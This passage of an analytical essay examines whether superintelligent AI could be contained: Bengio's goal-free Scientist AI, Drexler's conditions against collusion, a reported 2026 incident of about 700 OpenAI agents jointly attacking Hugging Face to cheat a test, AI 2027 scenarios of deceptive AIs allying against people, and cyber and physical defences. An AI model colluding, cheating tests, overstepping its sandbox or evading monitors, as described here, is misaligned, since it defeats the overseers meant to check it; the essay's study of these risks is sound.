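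Drexler allows a service to pursue a goal if the task is small enough. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a central system with no goals. Their "Scientist AI" would only explain what it observes and estimate how likely statements are to be true, however large the question. Researchers could use it to generate hypotheses, check what other AI systems propose to do, and help design safer superintelligence.

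According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build this system, with $40 million from philanthropists. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (July 2026), sets out a formal argument that the predictor would be safe.

The first step is to change the training data. For example, "our product is safe" on a company's website becomes "the company wrote that its product is safe". The predictor then has to estimate separately whether the product is safe, because the answer helps explain why the company wrote the sentence. This way, the predictor can learn that people lie to protect their jobs without learning to do the same.

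The second step is to ensure that training never rewards a prediction for what it causes. If developers kept whichever election forecaster was right, they might select one that swayed voters to match its forecasts. The predictor would instead learn from a fixed set of data. The election's outcome could go into the training data of a later version, but only as one more fact to explain.

Separate software would take any actions, and it would first ask the predictor about the danger. Let $p_1$ be the predicted chance of a particular harm if the system answers a question, and $p_0$ the chance if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if

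$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a limit that people set in advance. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% gives a difference of 0.70. Raising it from one in a million to two in a million gives 0.69, almost the same. A sensible limit therefore has to take account of how bad the harm would be and how likely it was anyway.

The central result puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

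$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among predictors with about the same training error, before training favours some over others. $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could make them at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because a predictor could cause a great disaster only by underestimating the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect $C$ to be small because training does not reward this.

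These are reasons to think the two numbers are small, but nobody has measured either for a real system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewritten training data should be like but do not give a finished method for producing it. They also acknowledge that the predictor might have beliefs it could not put into words, which would be hard to check.

The strongest objection is that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues conceded this in 2025, and the 2026 argument does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that extending the system to agents is part of its current research. Such an agent would at least have a goal that people could read in its software,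 and the predictor could warn them about the agent's plans. But an owner who wanted power could remove the warnings, so Scientist AI protects much better against hidden goals in AI than against people with dangerous goals.

Its most practical use may be to check agents that other companies have built. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to install a software update. The predictor would first estimate the possible benefits and harms, and independent controls would back it up in case it was wrong. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power for training the main components at scale. The system was still under construction in November, so it is not yet known whether a predictor without goals can keep up with the agents it is supposed to check.

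### What customers have chosen

Branwen predicted that AI systems that act would win out over those that only provide information, and customers' choices have largely borne this out. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Bengio and colleagues had warned that competition between companies and countries would favour more autonomous AI. Drexler's claim that general agents offer no compelling value now looks wrong as a description of what people will buy.

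But people who buy an agent want it to work for them. Users want different things, and many would switch to a competitor if their agent started pursuing its own plans. The market has rewarded AI that acts, remembers and keeps working without constant instructions, but it has given companies much less reason to build an agent with a lasting goal that nobody chose.

The demand for agents still makes one part of a takeover easier. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI has to use hacking or persuasion to gain access to people's money and communications, but users give personal agents that access themselves. If one model ran most of these agents and had a hidden aim, it would start with far more access than a system in a sealed laboratory. This makes a dominant agent somewhat more likely than if AI did only short, separate tasks, although competition between OpenAI, Meta and others makes it harder for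 one model to reach everybody.

Customers have the least influence over how AI companies use their own models. A company could set thousands of copies to work for many months on a single project, such as designing the next model, with shared records and one AI coordinating the work. That AI would be much closer than a personal assistant to the single agent people fear. A sharp fall in the share of research that people direct would therefore be more worrying than another ten million Muse accounts.

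## Whether many AI systems would check one another or join forces

Other AI systems might help people watch a power-seeking AI. Systems that don't share people's aims may not share one another's either. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* describes, but rejects, the resulting hope that people could ensure each system gains more from exposing the others than from helping them. For example, a government might have one company's model inspect the work of a competitor's model and reward it for every hidden fault it finds.

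However, the systems might gain more by cooperating against people than by checking one another. In an online exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky imagined 20 AIs, all much smarter than any human, that could get more by working together than by betraying one another. He thought it arrogant to expect that people could set a trap the AIs would not escape. If he is right, having many systems offers little protection, because they would act together whenever it mattered.

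Drexler was describing systems that engineers build for a purpose, so the engineers can decide what each one knows and which others it can contact. But Yudkowsky was thinking of superintelligences with long-term aims and the freedom to pursue them. An arrangement that works for the systems Drexler described may fail for these superintelligences.

### Drexler's case against collusion

In his 2019 report, Drexler considers "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. A ministry that wants a plan to protect its power grid could have several oracles propose plans and others look for flaws. Drexler assumes that engineers can make the oracles competent and control the information that reaches them, but he doesn't assume that any of them is honest. He lists five conditions that help oracles collude and five that disrupt collusion, and argues that good engineering tends to produce the disruptive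 conditions anyway.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Why engineers would choose the disruptive condition anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to agree | Many systems have to agree | Proposals from several different systems give better answers |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Any one of several critics can expose a misleading answer |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims | Proposers compete with one another, and critics look for their mistakes |
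| They meet repeatedly and see what the others do | They make one-off decisions, mostly out of sight | A fixed model starts every job with no memory of the last |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their shared situation | Each system gets only the information its task requires |

Memory matters because a conspiracy usually depends on later rewards and punishments. If neither system remembers that a critic overlooked a fault, the critic can't be rewarded for it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 revision of the argument, adds communication as a sixth condition. Collusion is easier when every system can communicate freely with every other than when messages can pass only through a few channels.

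Having more critics can make collusion harder. Suppose ten AI critics examine a plan that would secretly give AI systems more power. A critic gains 1 point by reporting it. If all ten stay silent, each gains 10 points, but if any of them reports the plan, the silent ones lose 10 because their developers stop using them. A critic then does better by staying silent only if it thinks there is more than a 55% chance that the other nine will all stay silent. If their choices are independent, it has to be about 94% sure that each one will stay silent. With 100 critics, that figure rises to 99.4%.

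But ten critics that were each 99% sure the others would stay silent would do best by staying silent too, and their confidence would prove justified. Yudkowsky's argument relies on this possibility, because he expects superintelligences to be very good at predicting one another. If the critics are copies that receive the same information, they will all make the same choice, so having 100 of them makes collusion no harder.

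Some people fear that superintelligent systems could conspire without communicating. Each could infer from scraps of information that others like it existed, and conclude that they would all reason in the same way. Drexler replies that systems this perceptive would also infer that the group included unlike systems, such as competitors and judges with the job of exposing them. They would therefore recognise that deceiving people together was risky or infeasible. This reply is convincing only if the judges really are different. If a developer had made every judge from the same base model, a perceptive system would work that out too.

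Drexler claims that people can build groups of AI systems that resist collusion, not that every group would resist it. In the online discussion where he debated Yudkowsky, he agreed with another participant that copies of one model might support one another's deceptions, and added that people should sometimes count them as a single source of information. His claim answers the argument that collusion is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about a company that saves money by using one model for every role.

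### Ten critics and one blind spot

Critics can also fail together without colluding. Suppose each critic has a 50% chance of reporting a particular fault. If ten critics work independently, the chance that they all miss it is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, so the group catches the fault 99.9% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that they all share a blind spot and cannot see the fault at all. With $n$ critics, a detection rate of $d$ for each, and a chance $b$ of a shared blind spot, the group's chance of catching the fault is

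$$P(\text{caught})=(1-b)\left[1-(1-d)^n\right]$$

| Number of critics | No shared blind spot | 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 80% |

Going from ten critics to 100 barely helps if they can all have the same blind spot. Adding a different kind of critic helps much more. Five critics of one kind and five of another, each kind with an independent 20% chance of a blind spot, would catch the fault 95% of the time.

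If any single critic can stop a plan, false alarms will stop some sound plans. If each of ten independent critics wrongly objects to 5% of sound plans, 40% of sound plans will draw at least one objection. People who get that many false alarms may stop listening. Requiring two objections would reduce the share of sound plans stopped to about 9%, and in the case without a blind spot the group would still catch 98.9% of the faults. But a conspiracy could then survive an objection from one honest critic, which weakens the second of Drexler's disruptive conditions.

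### How alike today's models are

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

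This is a bad sign for a panel of critics, since a developer would want the most accurate models on it. Two likely causes are that companies train their models on much of the same text and that developers sometimes train one model on another's answers. Copying keeps any one company from getting far ahead, but it may also give the followers' models the same blind spots as the leader's.

Similar mistakes don't prove similar aims, however. Two models may give the same wrong date for a battle without sharing an aim such as avoiding replacement. A hidden aim might depend on the later stages of training, which differ more between companies than the text used in early training does. There is much less evidence about shared aims than about shared wrong answers on tests, but shared aims matter more to the fear of a takeover.

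### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The best evidence that current AI systems cooperate unprompted comes from OpenAI's hacking test in July, when about 700 of the 1,200 agents in contact with one another attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files.

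Of the 533 agents using the shared message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Most of the 500 agents that appear from the totals to have refused were probably not active at the time.

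Some agents took a serious risk of failing their own task so that the others could learn something useful. A safety plan that relied on every AI caring only about its own score would have rested on a false assumption about these agents. One agent became an organiser and, while it was active, gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

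The cooperation was far from perfect, and the 700 agents looked more like a hurried organisation than a single mind. They sometimes ignored one another's requests to wait, undid one another's work or complained that someone had acted recklessly. After one agent accidentally passed itself off as another, some agents introduced a way to prove who had written a message, but at least one acted on such a message without checking the proof.

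Nearly every factor on Drexler's list favoured collusion, except the number of agents. About 95% of the participants were copies of one unreleased research model, and almost all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had been set tasks that were impossible to do honestly, so they had the same problem. They could communicate freely for days, and the attack could succeed even if some agents stayed out. One agent judged the attack malicious and declined to take part, and a reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted to honour it by name. Its refusal made little difference because the others didn't need it.

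The incident therefore supports Drexler's account of what makes collusion easy, but it is little evidence of how a varied group of critics would behave. It does cast doubt on his assumption that engineers can control what information reaches each system, since OpenAI intended to isolate its agents and failed. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this, so it isn't clear how much the agents would have cooperated without such training.

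Wijk and colleagues then faced the problem of shared blind spots in their own investigation. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining without question. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

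### Cooperation without an agreement

Much simpler systems, without the intelligence that Yudkowsky's argument assumes, can also learn to collude. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without being told to and without communicating. But the conditions suited collusion, because a few sellers competed repeatedly in a simulated market and could see one another's prices.

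Trivedi and colleagues (2026) use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society chooses arrangements that benefit it and avoids harmful ones. A superintelligence could be uncooperative in this sense and still be very good at conspiring with others, though the paper's title might suggest otherwise. The researchers object that developers usually train and test AI against a world that doesn't respond, such as a fixed collection of text or a fixed set of questions. Once an AI is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response to it. An AI can then meet its specification exactly and still help to make everyone worse off. Sellers that collude to keep prices high are a good example.

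The argument implies that an AI critic could catch 90% of the faults in last year's plans but far fewer once the proposing systems had adapted to what it looks for. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI against other parties that adapt, which would better predict how a group of critics would perform. Their paper is a position paper on AI design, not an experiment with superintelligence, so it can't show how likely collusion or honest checking is.

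### Why superintelligences might leave people out

Outside a carefully designed panel, rival AIs might openly agree to cooperate. Some people hope that this would protect humanity, because AIs that wanted to trade in peace would need property rights and courts, and people could benefit from the same laws. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

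They argue that two AIs could respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's. A person who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief and can't be trusted in business. Other AIs might likewise still see an AI that took people's factories as a good partner. People protect some animals, but only the ones they care about, and only as much as they care to.

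Two equally strong AIs could gain more by dividing what people own than by fighting each other. Suppose each AI owns 30% of the world's resources and people own the other 40%. If the AIs fight each other over everything, each has an even chance of winning, but the war destroys a third of the resources, so each can expect to end up with 33%. If they divide the human share instead, each gets 50%. They would leave people alone only if taking that share made each of them lose more than the 20 percentage points it would gain. People who can switch off data centres or refuse to run power stations may be able to inflict losses that large. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose this ability as AIs become much faster and more capable.

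In the late nineteenth century, European states behaved rather like these AIs. They had fought one another for centuries, yet at the Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting a single African ruler. But they also undercut one another. Ethiopia defeated Italy in 1896 with rifles it had bought from several European states. Strong powers can agree to exclude a weaker one even though some of them gain by helping it.

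The strongest part of the case for an alliance is that different aims alone would not stop misaligned AIs from cooperating. An AI that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only pencils would both prefer an even chance of ruling the world to being switched off. Both would therefore gain from removing the people who might switch them off, and they could settle their own conflict later.

The case also assumes that no powerful AI in the bargain cares about people. If one did, it could make human safety a condition of any deal, and the others might prefer accepting that to fighting. Building even one AI that cares about people could then protect them from the other AIs, provided it was strong enough that the others needed its consent.

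### The deal in "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, imagines such a bargain between the AIs of rival countries. The scenario aims for predictive accuracy but is presented as one of many possible futures. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, leads the AI race, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is about two months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, which wants to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid losing power. American officials worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary.

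The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues, and both countries have large arsenals of advanced weapons by 2029. Their AIs help them negotiate what looks like a peace treaty but is really a compromise between the two superintelligences. A new AI, Consensus-1, inherits the distorted aims of both, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and restricts the memory that Agent-4's copies share, which makes it harder for them to coordinate. Researchers then discover that Agent-4 has been working against them and shut it down.

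An honest AI may also be of little use for checking a more capable one. In the *AI 2027* scenario, people have Agent-3 test its more capable successor, Agent-4. Agent-3 isn't plotting with Agent-4, but it can't follow the reasoning of a
system that knows how to look good, and the warning signs it finds are too unreliable to settle the matter.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story so that two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. Elara-3, an AI built by one of these rivals, examines Agent-4 and grows increasingly confident that it is misaligned. Agent-4 casts suspicion on Elara-3 in return, and the human experts find the results ambiguous. The American government still concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The check works, but a copy of Agent-4 has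 already reached China and allied with DeepCent's AI. The two AIs build a joint organisation from hundreds of thousands of their copies, mixed so thoroughly that neither AI can easily betray the other.

The later story also ends with a treaty, but people do better under it. According to a reader discussing *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* on the forum LessWrong, Agent-4 gets at most 25% of the resources in space, DeepCent's AI gets at most 50%, and the rest is distributed through human institutions. Together the two scenarios show how much the outcome depends on whether people have a capable AI on their side before the bargaining starts, though neither is evidence that AIs would strike such a deal.

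### Whether the AIs could keep their promises

For AIs to make a deal, each must believe that the other will keep it, even if both would gain. Suppose two equally strong AIs agree to split the world, but one doubles its strength every month and the other every two months. After a year, the faster-growing AI is 64 times as strong as the other and could take everything. The slower-growing one can foresee this, so it has good reason to reject a mere promise, and perhaps to warn people while it still has some influence.

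Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might get around this problem by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly building a third AI to represent them both. The third method is especially powerful because neither AI has to trust the other after handing over control. People could not safely make the same kind of deal because they couldn't tell an honest design for the third AI from one that would cheat them.

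*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that an AI's values may not exist as an explicit formula that others can read and combine with their own, and that an AI might show the others code it doesn't run. Both difficulties apply to language models, which even their developers only partly understand. The AIs would also have to check the computers used to build the third AI, because either side might have tampered with them.

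A superintelligence might solve these problems, but that could take time, and the AIs would have little basis for trusting one another until then. Better methods for reading a model's internal workings would help people look for hidden aims and help AIs prove that their offers were honest. It would matter a great deal whether people or AIs had reliable methods first.

Until AIs can trust one another, people may be able to offer an AI more for reporting a takeover plot than it could expect from joining. Suppose two AIs have a 60% chance of taking over together, and each would get half the world. If failure is worth nothing, taking part is worth 30% of the world to each, which is more than any government would offer an informer. If the chance of success is only 2%, taking part is worth 1%, and a smaller but certain reward starts to look attractive when failure means permanent shutdown.

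The informer has to believe that it will get the reward. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that letting AIs own property and make contracts would help AIs and people cooperate, partly because an AI could then hold people to a bargain. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such laws would last. They imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the important decisions, and expect the human residents to end up running it despite those laws. The comparison fits a world in which AIs already control the police and the power stations. While people still control both, an AI that exposes a conspiracy has much better reason to expect its reward.

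## Whether defences built in advance could contain a superintelligent agent

Rewards and checks might still fail to prevent a dangerous AI system, and somebody might build one on purpose. In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that a hostile superintelligent agent would not necessarily take over if the world had prepared for it. His argument has four premises.

1. AI services can reach superintelligent ability before anyone builds a superintelligent agent.
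2. People can use those services to strengthen their defences.
3. Nobody of comparable ability works against them while they prepare.
4. The resulting defences are strong enough to hold back any agent that comes later.

If all four are true, people could live safely alongside superintelligent agents that don't share their values, without first having to work out how to give every such agent good values.

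Drexler also expects the defenders to have powerful AI of their own, whereas many earlier discussions imagined one superintelligence in a sealed box trying to outwit its human guards. He thinks the rest of the world will have more AI capability than any single system, so an agent that escaped would face others as capable as itself. He calls his account an abstract sketch, and it describes a safe world in more detail than the way to reach one.

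### How the world would prepare

Preparation would begin with design contests in which some AI services invent attacks and others design defences against them. Drexler suggests setting up the simulations so that attackers have better technology than seems possible, while defenders have far greater numbers. For example, the attackers' drones might fly twice as fast as any real drone, but the defenders might have a hundred times as many. A defence that still won would have some margin against surprises. Thorough contests would have to cover nearly every weapon the laws of physics allow.

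Governments or other organisations would then install the winning defences before any dangerous agent existed, with more computers and equipment than the contests had shown were needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly recommends building, testing and integrating useful AI tools early, so that people already use them widely when progress speeds up.

Surveillance would continue after that, to cap the physical harm that anyone untrustworthy could do. If an AI ran a robot factory, inspectors would need to know how many robots it could make in a month and whether the defenders could stop all of them, but they would not need to know what the AI was thinking.

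Protective measures would then keep every such threat well within what the defenders could handle. Crude measures might harshly limit what people could own or build, but Drexler thinks better-designed ones could be milder.

All of this concerns physical attack. An agent would not have to defeat the defences if it persuaded people to hand over control or won the trust of those who ran them.

### Whether the defences would come first

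Drexler's first premise is about superintelligent agents, so agents already in use, such as OpenAI's Dots, don't refute it. But today's AI makes a long interval between services and agents less likely, because the same general model can answer questions and run as an agent. Once a superintelligent model exists, someone could turn it into an agent within days.

The defenders therefore need enough time with a powerful model before anyone dangerous has a similar one. If installing the defences takes two years and the head start is three months, most of the world will still be unprotected when the head start ends. Defenders could start with weaker AI, and to some extent they already have. They would then be relying on weaker systems' designs against a stronger system, which is why Drexler wants such wide margins.

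Drexler expects the world as a whole to have more AI capability than any single system. That expectation could also prove wrong if one organisation pulled far ahead, which he accepts is possible. That organisation would then own the best defensive services, and everyone else would have to trust it or do without them.

### Whether anyone would oppose the preparations

Drexler calls the preparation "unopposed". On a narrow reading, this means no hostile superintelligence exists yet to interfere, which is true by assumption if defensive services come first. It is much harder to believe that no person or government would interfere.

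A country that could shoot down every incoming missile could also attack others without fearing retaliation, so its rivals would have a reason to sabotage the shield, or even to strike before it was finished. Drexler recognises this danger. Deterrence depends on offensive weapons, so when one country arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm as well. He wants "genuinely defensive" services that protect everyone without threatening anyone. But a missile shield that would be harmless in a country with no missiles is alarming in one with thousands, so whether a defence threatens others depends on what else its owner has.

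Drexler sets aside what he calls thorny questions about people's perceptions and preferences, and says only that powerful actors who dislike risk might find that their interests align well enough. That is possible because no government would gain from an AI that overthrew all of them. But rival governments could agree on this and still refuse to let each other inspect their data centres.

The AI services that design the defences could also undermine them. A misaligned service might leave a gap for a later system to use, and critics built from the same model might miss the gap or collude to hide it.

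### The cost of attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is how much it costs to attack compared with the cost of protecting against the attack. The idea comes from military studies, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains. Suppose it costs a defender $r$ dollars to stop each dollar's worth of attack. A defender with a budget of $D$ can then hold off an attacker with a budget of $A$ if

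$$D>rA$$

If $r$ is 10, a world that spends $1 trillion on defence can hold off an agent with less than $100 billion. Drexler uses this reasoning to answer the objection that attack is easier than defence. He expects civilisation to be able to put enormous resources into its own survival, and with enough resources a defender can win even when attack is easier.

But an attacker can choose where to strike. If the defender has to protect $n$ places and can't move its defences between them in time, it needs

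$$D>nrA$$

With 50 power grids to protect, the same $1 trillion is enough only against an agent with less than $2 billion. Superior resources therefore protect the world only while the agent is fairly poor. An agent that spent several years getting rich legally could be too strong to contain by the time it attacked.

Drexler's contests could also remove the defenders' technological advantage. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the offence-defence balance may matter most when a technology is close to its performance ceiling, because defenders can no longer count on having something better. The contests are meant to explore nearly everything up to that ceiling. A later agent might eventually discover the same designs, and the outcome would then depend on each side's numbers and on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

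Research on defence can also help attackers directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that find software flaws, which help both people trying to fix them and people trying to exploit them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that deciding which side is ahead overall is probably not very useful. Either way, the aim is to find technology and policies that shift the balance towards defence.

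### Finding and fixing software flaws

Software should favour defenders, because each program has a limited number of flaws and everyone can apply the same repair. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender with equally good tools each independently find a share $p$ of them. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker can expect to have $100p(1-p)$ flaws left to use.

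| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides get better tools, the advantage goes first to the attacker and later to the defender. Superintelligent services might take the search to the bottom of the table, but only if defenders repair flaws as quickly as they find them, which they did not do in 2026.

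*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded vulnerabilities by November 13. Another count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new vulnerabilities with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

Attackers have exploited 1,363 of the flaws, or about 1.4%. That share has stayed steady, so twice as many flaws gives attackers about twice as many ways in. Attackers have also become faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

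In July, a VulnCheck researcher thought that AI was helping people discover flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But Google's September figures, which use a narrower count, show 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two thirds more per month (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a repair to find the flaw. Each repair would then put anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger.

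Speed matters most once someone has published a working demonstration of an attack. The security firm CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using such demonstrations began within 48 hours of publication. America's cybersecurity agency gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, and most other organisations have no such deadline.

In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, reporting and patching software flaws has lagged behind finding them. The company lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. It also searches open-source programs and reports what it finds to their maintainers, many of them volunteers. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had found 37,966 possible flaws and reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects. It knew of 629 that maintainers had patched.

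*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count of fixes from VulnCheck, which found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The higher count includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered Anthropic's report (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Maintainers had fixed 4% or 12% of the reported flaws, depending on the count.

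VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the total number of findings grew by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in a harsh verdict, and its count leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make privately to their own software. But Anthropic itself says that human review limits the pace.

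Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had examined or published 34 of them. Nineteen did not describe real vulnerabilities, and six described minor ones. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of them now have fixes. Careful checking seems to get flaws fixed, but so far it has been slow.

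Better AI could do much of this checking and write the repairs as well, but installing them is harder to speed up. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. It also mentions suspicions that hurried patching contributed to a series of outages in November. *Tech outages are piling up* (Associated Press, 2026) reports no evidence that the outages were linked, although the US director of national intelligence attributed one, at the National Security Agency, to patching.

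A large bank can afford all this, but a small hospital with old, custom-built software may not be able to. An agent seeking computers could take them from whoever had the weakest defences. Drexler's plan therefore works only if nearly everyone is protected. Judging by the 2026 figures, protecting them will probably take much longer than inventing the defences.

### What verified software guarantees

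Drexler suggests that mathematically provable security guarantees, which he calls "unhackable", could avoid the endless search for flaws. He notes that some operating systems already have them. His example is seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart.

seL4 has a computer-checked mathematical proof that the kernel always behaves exactly as its specification requires. Ordinary testing tries a program on many inputs and may miss the one that breaks it. The proof rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it, which attackers often use to take over a machine. On some types of processor, the proof extends to the final machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler that translates the source code into it.

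If an attacker takes over one program on such a computer, the kernel can still stop the attacker from reaching the others. For example, a hospital could run an old, vulnerable scheduling program on the same computer as its ventilator controls, and a break-in through the scheduling program need not affect the controls.

The guarantee assumes that the hardware works as the proof's model describes, and people still have to check the start-up code and some low-level instructions by other means. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that secrets might leak through channels missing from the model, such as timing. If a program takes slightly longer when a digit of a password is correct, someone who measures the delay can learn the password without breaking any rule in the proof. Sison (2026) describes continuing work to prove that seL4 prevents certain timing leaks, which requires new guarantees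 about the hardware. He also finds that what developers would expect from seL4's manual is "not quite yet what's been proved".

A verified kernel also doesn't make the programs that run on it correct, so it doesn't make a whole computer "unhackable", let alone an organisation. A bank's payment program could send money to the wrong account while the kernel worked perfectly, and an employee could still give a password to a persuasive caller.

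Even so, verification helps the defenders. In the example of the 100 flaws, an attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed. A proof can rule out every flaw of a certain kind, including those nobody has found. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to produce "rock-solid systems" to replace today's fragile software. If AI made proofs practical for most important programs, verification could be a better defence than finding and patching flaws one at a time. The owners would still have to replace the software they have now.

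### Biology and physical force

Disease is a harder case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A software company can send a repair to a billion devices overnight, but a new medicine has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* also warns that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a harmful biological agent designed with a weaker AI. In the cost formula, $r$ would then be extremely large or have no finite value, and a bigger budget would not help.

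Drexler's approach would have to rely on general protection put in place before an outbreak. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and early detection work against many diseases, and nobody has to know in advance which one will appear. These measures could slow an outbreak enough for people to develop a treatment. But protecting eight billion people at $100 each would cost $800 billion, so the defenders would need a very large advantage in resources.

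Attackers may also have the advantage with some physical weapons. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reviewed a range of military scenarios in 2019 and found that the balance between attack and defence varied a great deal, and that missiles probably favoured the attacker. If an interceptor costs three times as much as a missile and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, stopping a $1 million missile costs $6 million.

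Surveillance is most useful against armies, because they need factories, fuel and metal. Inspectors who missed dangerous code might still notice a new plant able to produce a million drones. They could also act before the drones were built, which is usually cheaper than shooting them down. Many factories have peaceful uses, though, so inspectors would have to judge how quickly a plant that made delivery drones could switch to weapons. An agent that took over an existing army would avoid this scrutiny, because inspectors would already have accepted the army's weapons as legitimate.

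### When the defence system becomes the ruler

A security system that could contain any superintelligence could also contain any human opponent. It would monitor what every factory could produce and have enough force to stop anyone who became too strong. Whoever commanded it would have much of the power of Bostrom's singleton, and a government that disliked their decisions could not build up the means to resist.

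Drexler's partial answer is that the services should be impartial, and that AI can help design and carry out security policies without being an agent that pursues its own goals. Such a system might resemble a fire service, which has the power to break down doors but doesn't decide how people live. This makes it less likely that the AI itself would become the ruler, but does much less to prevent people from ruling through it.

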